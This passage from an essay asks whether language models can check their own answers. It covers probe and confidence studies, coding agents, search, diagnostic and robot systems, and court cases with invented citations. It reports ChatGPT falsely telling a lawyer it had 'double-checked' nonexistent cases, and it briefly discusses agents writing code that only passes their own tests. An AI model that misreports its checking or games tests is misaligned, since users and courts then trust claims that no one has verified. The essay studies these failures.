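The ranges come from different analyses of the same data. Among wrong answers, token probability was useless for predicting which errors Gemma would catch, as a second-order account would suggest. The weaker result for changed answers suggests that the activity contains some information about whether Gemma knows a better answer, but 61 percent is not far above chance.

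### Interventions at the line break

To test whether Gemma uses this activity, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer in the second prompt with an average of other answers, so that Gemma had no information about which answer it was judging. They then restored the original activity at one position in one layer, using 1,000 questions.

| Condition | Gemma's d′ |
|---|---|
| Normal prompt | 1.17 |
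| Answer averaged out | 0.09 |
| Activity restored at the last token of the answer | 1.23 |
| Activity restored at the line break | 0.89 |
| Activity restored one token after the line break | No recovery |

Restoring the line break brought back about three quarters of Gemma's ability to detect errors. Probes could also predict the verdict from the token after the line break, but restoring that token had no effect, so the signal there predicts the verdict without causing it.

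By contrast, ablating the information at the line break alone had no effect in any layer. Removing it from the answer's last token did great damage in the earlier layers, and removing it from both places did even more damage in some middle layers. In layer 27, for example, d′ was 0.82 without the last token's information and 0.31 without either. Gemma can therefore use the signal at the line break but doesn't need it, because the answer's last token carries much of the same information.

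Restoring the activity at the line break might help only because it carries the content of the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had already tested this for stated confidence. They moved the activity at the line break from a question Gemma was unsure about into a run where it was sure of a different answer, and its stated confidence fell. Moving activity the other way raised it. Swaps between two equally confident answers caused only a general disturbance, so the activity seems to carry confidence as well as content. When the researchers blocked the last token of the prompt from drawing directly on the question and answer, Gemma's rating hardly changed. Gemma had apparently formed its assessment when it finished reading the answer, then retrieved it when prompted for a rating.

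The main results held in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, whose accuracy rose from 58.5 to 63.2 percent. Qwen confirmed 95 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones. Averaging out the answer lowered Qwen's d′ from 1.44 to 0.83, and restoring the line break raised it to 1.25. Gemma also improved on a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, but it was much worse at detecting its errors on that task.

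In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma wrong answers to 1,929 questions, written by GPT-4o and labelled as a candidate's. Gemma accepted 31 percent of the plausible answers, 11 percent of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2 percent of those unrelated to the question. It accepted 59 percent of its own wrong answers to the same questions. Gemma's own errors are by definition the ones that its stored knowledge made most attractive, just as people miss "Moses" where they would notice "Nixon". This is a simpler explanation for the higher rate than favouritism like that which people showed towards their own arguments about greengrocers.

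### What the signal follows

Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim that models lack metacognition entirely and have no inner signal of doubt. The results from Gemma and Qwen are good evidence that this is false. Both models have a signal that forms before anyone asks for a judgment, varies with the quality of the answer, and can change the model's later output. The signal also does more than separate easy questions from hard ones. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma answer each question 20 times at a higher temperature to estimate how reliably it could answer correctly. The direction that predicted this reliability was almost unrelated to the direction that predicted its verdicts.

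A critic could still object that the signal is a weak guide to truth. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly Gemma leaned towards "yes" or "no", but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Over all the questions, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did, by 76 percent to 74. So the second-order signal explains Gemma's assessments of its answers better than the first-order signal does, but it isn't clearly better at identifying which answers are right.

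Two months later, Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, studied this difference in eight models, four of them reasoning models. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence before being told that it could either show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". On average, stated confidence predicted this choice 16 points better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at the line break predicted the choice 94 percent of the time and correctness 66 percent, on the same pairwise measure as before. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence also made it withhold more answers.

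Any model that withholds an answer when its confidence is low would show part of this gap, because even an excellent estimate of the truth would predict the model's choices better than it predicted the facts. To deal with this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted which answers the model would withhold (a median of 64 percent) but not which were correct (49 percent). The analysis assumes that token probability captures most of the model's evidence about its answer, which is less plausible for reasoning models because their evidence is spread over a long text.

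A model's stated confidence therefore seems largely to reflect how ready it is to stand by its answer. That readiness is still somewhat related to truth, since every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. In this it resembles the Haifa students' confidence on the deceptive questions.

All of these signals compare an answer with what the model has stored. If most of the training text repeated the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, the signal at the line break would probably mark it as true. After "It is raining in Oslo now", the signal might reflect that Oslo is a rainy city, but it couldn't reflect today's weather.

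### The search for a record of truth

Other researchers have looked for something more ambitious, a direction in a model's activity that separates true statements from false ones on any subject. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find one without telling the probe which statements were true. The probe gives a statement the score p₊ and its negation the score p₋, and training makes this quantity small:

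(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The penalty is 0.01 when the probe scores a statement 0.9 and its negation 0.1, but 0.25 when it scores both 0.5. To keep the penalty low, the probe has to favor one clearly and score the other correspondingly low. Truth meets this requirement because a statement and its negation can't both be true, but so does any other property that belongs to exactly one of the two, such as being what most people believe.

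Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, reviews research on whether language models' internal activity distinguishes true statements from false ones. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on this activity that judged 60 to 80 percent of statements correctly, even on new topics. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then reported that a single direction in the activity separated true from false across several collections of statements. However, some researchers later found that the direction changes with the task, the layer and the instructions, or that the separation weakens when statements look unlike those used to train the classifier. Others found that some factual errors look the same inside a model as successful recall.

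Lu asks whether probes trained on right and wrong answers detect correctness at all. This is hard to establish because a model's judgment of its answers usually agrees with the facts. Gemma confirmed 98 percent of its right answers and rejected 32 percent of its wrong ones, so a probe that detected only Gemma's verdict would classify its answers as right or wrong with 82 percent accuracy. A researcher could mistake that score for evidence that the probe detects correctness.

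To separate an answer's correctness from the model's judgment of it, Lu collected cases where the two conflict. Four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, answered each question eight times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the model separately whether it believed them. For 14 × 14, for example, a model might reject the right answer, 196, and endorse a wrong one, 197. A probe for correctness should then score 196 higher than 197, while a probe for the model's judgment should do the reverse.

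Lu fitted probes to arithmetic and other mathematics problems and tested them on questions about film actors, and vice versa. Probes fitted only to right and wrong answers scored an endorsed wrong answer above a rejected right one in 57 to 87 percent of pairs. Lu then used all four combinations of right or wrong and endorsed or rejected to estimate a separate direction for each property. The direction for endorsement carried over to the other subject in all eight tests, ranking 57 to 93 percent of pairs correctly. The direction for correctness ranked only 17 to 44 percent correctly, which is worse than chance. Two further sets of multiple-choice questions showed the same pattern.

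The difference between the two directions remained after adjusting for the probability of the answer's text, so the probes weren't just detecting likely wording. However, a model's judgment may itself depend on how familiar or fluent an answer seems, and Lu's experiment can't separate these influences from real knowledge.

The test puts the probes at a disadvantage because it uses only cases in which the model was confident and wrong. If a model's judgment draws on all the evidence in its network, a probe that reads the same evidence will go wrong in the same cases, so it could score below chance on this test even if it is usually accurate. Lu doesn't claim to measure how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use. The probes were also linear, and a more flexible probe might do better.

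The model's activity may also contain slightly more information than its verdict. Within mathematics, the direction for correctness did work in one of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B. Hadas Orgad and colleagues had earlier found that a model can encode the right answer while consistently giving a wrong one. But it is hard to see how any probe could detect truth itself, because, as Fodor's condition implies, the world can affect a system's judgment only through the signals the system has received. For example, a scanner that read Anna's beliefs perfectly would still report rain whenever the sprinkler fooled her.

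### Training a model to predict its own mistakes

If a model's ordinary signals follow its own judgment too closely, developers might train it to predict its accuracy better. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering factual multiple-choice questions, how likely they were to choose the right option. Before training, the models' stated estimates barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, a probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics left out of the training.

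Yax and colleagues compared these estimates with another quantity, which they call output consistency. If a question has M options and the model gives option i the probability pᵢ, then

consistency = 1 − H / ln M, with H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

A model that spreads its probability evenly across the options scores 0 for consistency, and one that puts all of it on a single option scores 1. Suppose a model answering a question with four options gives one wrong option a probability of 97 percent and each of the others 1 percent. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88.

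The trained estimates followed accuracy closely only on questions similar to the training material. For one model trained on medical questions and tested on new medical topics, the estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the consistency of its answers and 0.81 with their accuracy. The estimates were far too high on questions where the model reliably picked the same wrong option. In arithmetic, where the test questions resembled the training questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. A model seems to learn quickly to predict how consistently it will give an answer, and only later, and for familiar kinds of question, whether that answer is right. On unfamiliar subjects, its estimate then adds little evidence that an answer is correct beyond the fact that the model keeps giving it.

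A model's own activity may also be no better than other models' activity for making such predictions. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) fitted probes to three models that take images as well as text. Before a model had solved any questions, probes of its own activity predicted which kinds of task it was bad at no better than probes of the other two models' activity did.

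### Recognising a name

Some of a model's mistakes come from answering questions about people it has never come across, and its internal activity contains a useful warning of these cases. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied models with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a model's activity at each point as a combination of a few patterns from a large collection. They found directions in that activity that respond to whether the model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Intervening on these directions changed whether a chat model declined to answer. The directions also affected later parts of the network that normally carry facts about the athlete or film to the end of the question, where the model begins its answer.

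The autoencoder had learned its patterns from the base model, so the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names evidently existed before chat training taught the model to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. This is further evidence against the view that a text predictor has no basis for saying "I don't know". Nobody explicitly trained the base model to track which names were familiar, but doing so presumably helps it predict text.

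A model can recognise a name without having learned a particular fact about that person. For example, a model trained on many papers by Adam Kalai might recognise his name but not have learned when he was born. If recognition made the model more likely to answer, it would be more likely to invent a birthday for him than for someone whose name it did not recognise.

### Following rules that no text has followed

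A model could recognise a name just because it occurs often in the training text. Some critics think everything models do comes from statistics of this kind. In 2021, Emily Bender and her colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot", which many people now use for the view that models only recombine words according to which ones tend to occur together. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested a strong version of that view with invented languages. They described each language in English, without examples, and chose rules whose correct results would be very unlikely as ordinary text. They measured only what the models wrote, not their internal activity.

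In one of three groups of tasks, a prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English. When the prompt described the pairs as building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, the pairs made up 57 percent of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical story. When the prompt contained the same list but asked for an ordinary English story, they made up 0.2 percent. Listing the pairs in the prompt was therefore not enough to make GPT-4o use them.

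In another group of tests, models had to add an irrelevant verb to each verb in a text and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the instructions also required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose verbs less similar to the originals. No particular word in the instructions could have produced this change, since the instructions referred to a relation between meanings.

The hardest tasks were translations from one invented language into another. In one task, the endings "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz" mark the past, present and future in the first language, but the future, past and present in the second. A model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. The task also involved about a dozen other rules, covering vocabulary, word order and family relationships. Qwen3 32B with reasoning turned on sometimes produced the exact answer. It did far better than the other models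 on a second translation task, in which the answer shared no characters with the prompt. Its median similarity to the correct answer was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o.

These results make it hard to maintain that models respond only to which words usually go together. They are less conclusive about models trained only to predict text. The only base model in the study, Llama 3 70B, used the rare letter pairs barely more often when told to write in them than when told to write English, and it showed no detectable success on the harder translation. But it responded to the instruction about unrelated verbs, and its attempts at the easier translation were closer to the answer than random strings were. The other models had all received further training, some of it in following instructions. All five models were well behind the best ones by the time the study appeared.

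Searle could also accept every result, because the man in the room might follow a rule about verb endings without understanding a sentence. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that models form abstractions from the content of instructions, and they say this is not evidence of human-like understanding. The tasks also did not require a model to judge whether anything was true, since a perfect translation of a false sentence is also false.

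## Deployed systems that test answers against the world

The signals inside Gemma can't reveal today's weather, but many systems built around language models can find it out. They search the web, run programs, take readings and sometimes move machines. These abilities make them a separate test of step 3 of the five-step argument, which describes the bare model.

### A coding agent and its tests

A coding agent is a language model inside software that lets it edit files and run programs. A user might ask one to write a function that returns the number of days in February of any year.

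1. The agent writes a function that returns 29 if the year divides by 4 but not by 100, and 28 otherwise.
2. The computer reads the code. If a bracket is missing, it refuses to run it, whatever the code is for.
3. A test calls the function with the year 2000 and reports that it expected 29 but got 28.
4. The surrounding software adds this report to the text in front of the model. The model writes that years divisible by 400 are leap years after all, changes the function and runs the test again, which passes.

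Step 2 checks only form. Step 3 runs the code, which produces new evidence about what the program does. Before that, the model could only predict it. Bender and Koller thought it ridiculous to ask a model trained only on Java code to run a program, but an agent can have the computer run it.

However, the computer only compares 28 with 29 and has no independent information about calendars. The test is right only because whoever wrote it entered the correct number of days for February 2000. Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year, which it wasn't, so a test written to match Excel would fail a correct function and push the agent to break it.

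Agents often write their own tests. If this agent wrongly believed that 2000 was not a leap year, it could write both the function and the test on that assumption, and the test would pass. This is like Wittgenstein's example of buying a second copy of the newspaper to confirm what the first one said. Such a test can still catch code that doesn't do what the agent intended, so it is closest to a check against intention. A test written by someone who has consulted a calendar checks the code against knowledge that the agent may lack.

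### False statements with and without search

For ordinary questions of fact, the usual tool is a search engine. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a 2024 test, has 4,326 short questions with one right answer each, and marks every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o answered 38 percent correctly from memory, while a version with web search answered 90 percent. The test favours search because its question writers had to find a web page that supported each answer. Search would help much less with questions that nobody has answered online or that many pages answer wrongly.

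Errors also remain in everyday use. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it used another model to check answers to typical ChatGPT requests for mistakes, with search turned on. The checking model found at least one major factual error in 4.8 percent of GPT-5's answers when GPT-5 reasoned first and in 11.6 percent when it didn't, compared with 22 percent for o3, an earlier reasoning model. This measure counts an answer with one major error the same as an answer with five.

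Error rates also depend on how a test treats "I don't know". OpenAI published these SimpleQA results for two small models working without search. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

o4-mini would rank first by number of correct answers, although it made nearly three times as many false statements as the newer model. Much like the Haifa students, the newer model gave only slightly fewer correct answers but was right far more often when it did answer.

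AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge and hallucination from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. In the version released in November 2025, a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining scores zero. This penalty suits a model that answers only when it is more than 50 percent confident. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 53 percent of the questions correctly but rarely declined the others. Its hallucination rate was 88 percent, so about 41 percent of all its responses were false.

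All of these models are at least a year old, so the figures are a better guide to the effects of search and scoring than to how often the newest systems are wrong.

### Choosing which tests to order

A doctor has to decide what to find out, whereas a search finds what somebody has already written down. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that makes such decisions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the set-up.

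The test uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient. At each turn it can ask about the patient's history or examination, order tests, or give a final diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the system asks for it.

MAI-DxO has one model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses, with probabilities. Another picks tests that best separate them. A third argues against the favourite and proposes tests that could prove it wrong. (The remaining two watch the cost and check the wording of requests.) Suppose the panel gives one disease a probability of 60 percent and its only rival 40 percent. A scan that is positive in nine out of ten patients with either disease is useless. If a different scan is positive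 in 90 percent of patients with the first disease and 10 percent of those with the second, a negative result gives

0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14

so the favourite falls from 60 to 14 percent. The five doctors are hardly independent of one another, since they are one model in different roles, but the scan result doesn't come from that model.

According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system in the published study found the right diagnosis in 83 percent of the complex cases, while physicians who could use textbooks and online references did so in 36 percent. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent. The physicians worked alone, and the study did not include the specialists who would normally see such unusual patients.

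The panel may account for only part of the accuracy. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 reached 78.6 percent accuracy with a simple instruction to ask questions and order tests. MAI-DxO, built on o3, reached 79.9 percent while spending less than a third as much on tests. In its most accurate setting, it reached 85.5 percent.

This is only partly a check against the world, because the system tests its guesses against a case file supplemented with invented results. When the system orders a test that the real doctors never did, the gatekeeper, which also has the final diagnosis, generates a result that fits the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, real and invented, and judged that none revealed the diagnosis. But real test results are sometimes misleading, and results invented to fit the case are probably misleading less often.

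Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes an experiment with the opposite strengths. Researchers gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of real emergency patients in Boston as they stood at three points in their care, and the model did better overall than two experienced physicians. The evidence was real, but hospital staff had chosen and collected it. A planned trial at the same hospital would combine the strengths of both experiments. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that Microsoft will test how well its system sorts patients by urgency in the emergency waiting room.

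### A robot that has to look

The language model in the robot SayCan only suggested actions. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which language models themselves control a simulated humanoid robot by writing and running code. The robot has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

Each model practised each of ten tasks five times. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details, and could keep only the notes and code it had written during practice. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought. Nearly all the models failed at loading the dishwasher,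 and between them they got five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts. None got any laundry into the washing machine.

In one task, the robot has to play a chess move that gives checkmate. Naming the right move isn't enough, because the model succeeds only if the piece ends up on the right square and the robot's hand has let go of it. The test doesn't directly measure truthfulness, though. The score depends on the state of the room, so a model that dropped a plate and reported success would score no lower than one that admitted the accident.

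Another simulated test comes closer to measuring what the check contributes, because the experimenters removed parts of it. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article from a Chinese financial news site, reports that when the system no longer received feedback on how far the robot's movements had missed their targets, its success rate at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 percent, and the number of planning decisions per task rose from 16.7 to 35.6. Without a record of earlier steps, it put blocks into a box in only two of four arrangements, down from all four. In both failures, the robot picked up the block and then kept trying to place it the same way.

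Four arrangements is a very small sample, and the article doesn't make clear how many attempts the percentages are based on. The repeated failures are still instructive, because the robot could detect that the block wasn't in the box, but without a record of what it had tried, nothing prompted it to try something else. Schnider's psychiatrist was in a similar position each time she set out to find her patients.

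### Whether a tool only supplies more text

Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that tools only make a model more convincing, and that the model has no place inside it where a claim can be "tested, withdrawn, or defended". In their view, the programmer who wrote the test or the doctor who wrote the case file makes the judgment, and the result only gives the model a longer text to continue.

One reply is that people's senses and instruments also supply only signals, as the arguments of Fodor and Davidson suggest. A doctor reading a blood test relies on the judgment of whoever built the machine and set the normal range, so ruling out evidence that someone else has prepared would leave doctors with very little.

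Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also weaken their own case in explaining human reliability. They describe people's judgment as slow, imperfect and biased, but say that the world, other people and institutions "continually push back". Much of the correction, then, comes from outside the person. A failing test constrains a coding agent in the same way, since the agent can't make it pass by writing more fluently. They even allow that a model's output can be grounded when "external mechanisms impose additional constraints".

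Part of the objection still holds, because evidence helps only a system that responds to it properly, and a tool can't guarantee that. Madiraju's models accepted a price that the problem did not support, and a model that treats a search result the same way will repeat whatever the page says. An agent under pressure to pass a test may also write code that returns 29 days for February 2000 but still gets 2400 wrong. People also believe bad websites and teach to the test. The reply therefore refutes the claim that a system with tools *cannot* check its statements, but it doesn't show how well a given system does so.

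### Six cases that did not exist

The most public failures to check answers have been in court. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York over a knee injury, and the airline asked the judge to dismiss the case because the suit was filed too late. Steven Schwartz, one of the passenger's lawyers, used ChatGPT to look for earlier decisions in his client's favour. In March 2023 a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and submitted the resulting court filing. Six of the decisions it cited, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, did not exist.

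Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it said yes. When he asked for its source, it apologised for the confusion and wrote that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case existed and was available in two legal databases. The version he used could not search any database. It had produced the words people use after checking something, and Schwartz believed it had checked. He later told the court he had not realised ChatGPT could make up cases.

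At least four checks could have caught the error.

- The model could have declined to cite a case it had no good record of.
- Schwartz could have looked the decisions up.
- LoDuca could have read them before signing.
- The airline's lawyers could try to find them, and did.

The airline's lawyers told the judge, P. Kevin Castel, that they couldn't find several of the decisions. He ordered the passenger's lawyers to file copies, and they filed more text from ChatGPT. The court then asked the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese*, who confirmed that there was no such case. In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

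Asking ChatGPT again was unlikely to expose the error, because the second answer came from the same source as the first. The airline's lawyers and the clerk checked records that ChatGPT had no part in writing. The airline's lawyers also had a strong motive to check, which Schwartz lacked once he had found what he wanted.

The problem continued after the case. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions involving material invented by AI, and it had passed 500 entries by November 2025. Some of the people responsible were lawyers and others were representing themselves. The database can include only inventions that somebody noticed, so it is little help in estimating how many go unnoticed. It doesn't give an error rate either, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI and check properly.

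### How far people rely on being checked

American federal courts already had a rule for this situation. A lawyer who signs a filing vouches that, after a reasonable inquiry, its claims have a proper basis. The rule makes a duty of something close to step 1 of the five-step argument. If people always checked what they said, courts would hardly need the rule or penalties for breaking it.

The medical study offers a rough measure of how much people depend on outside sources. EconoTimes reports that physicians working from memory correctly diagnosed 22 percent of the complex cases, while those with books and the internet correctly diagnosed 36 percent. If the two groups were equally able, nearly two fifths of the second group's correct diagnoses depended on being able to look things up. These cases were exceptionally hard, and doctors need much less help to diagnose a sore throat.

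Review by other people adds a check, but a weaker one than its reputation suggests. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and her colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* put eight deliberate weaknesses into a research paper and sent it to reviewers. The 221 who replied found two of them on average. Three reviewers, each with an independent one in four chance of spotting a given flaw, would all miss it about 42 percent of the time (0.75³). In practice they will do worse, since some flaws are hard for everyone to spot. Scientific reviewing improves papers, but much of the correction comes later, when researchers try to use a result and find that it fails.

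The comparison with models therefore depends heavily on who or what checks the speaker. A lawyer is more reliable with an opponent, a judge and a clerk than alone, and a model is more reliable with a test suite. Even with such checks, people and models respond differently to being corrected. Schwartz paid part of a fine and presumably hasn't made the same mistake since. The fine changed nothing in the model, which could have invented another case for the next person who asked. Someone has to arrange for a model's corrections to carry forward, for example by having the system keep notes, as the robot's controllers did, or by training a new model on the old one's mistakes.

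Social checks also lose their value if everyone consults the same source. In 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that their staff had drafted with help from AI and that contained errors such as invented quotations. Lawyers in the cases had read the rulings and noticed problems. If they had relied on the same AI tools to read the rulings for them, the errors might have remained.
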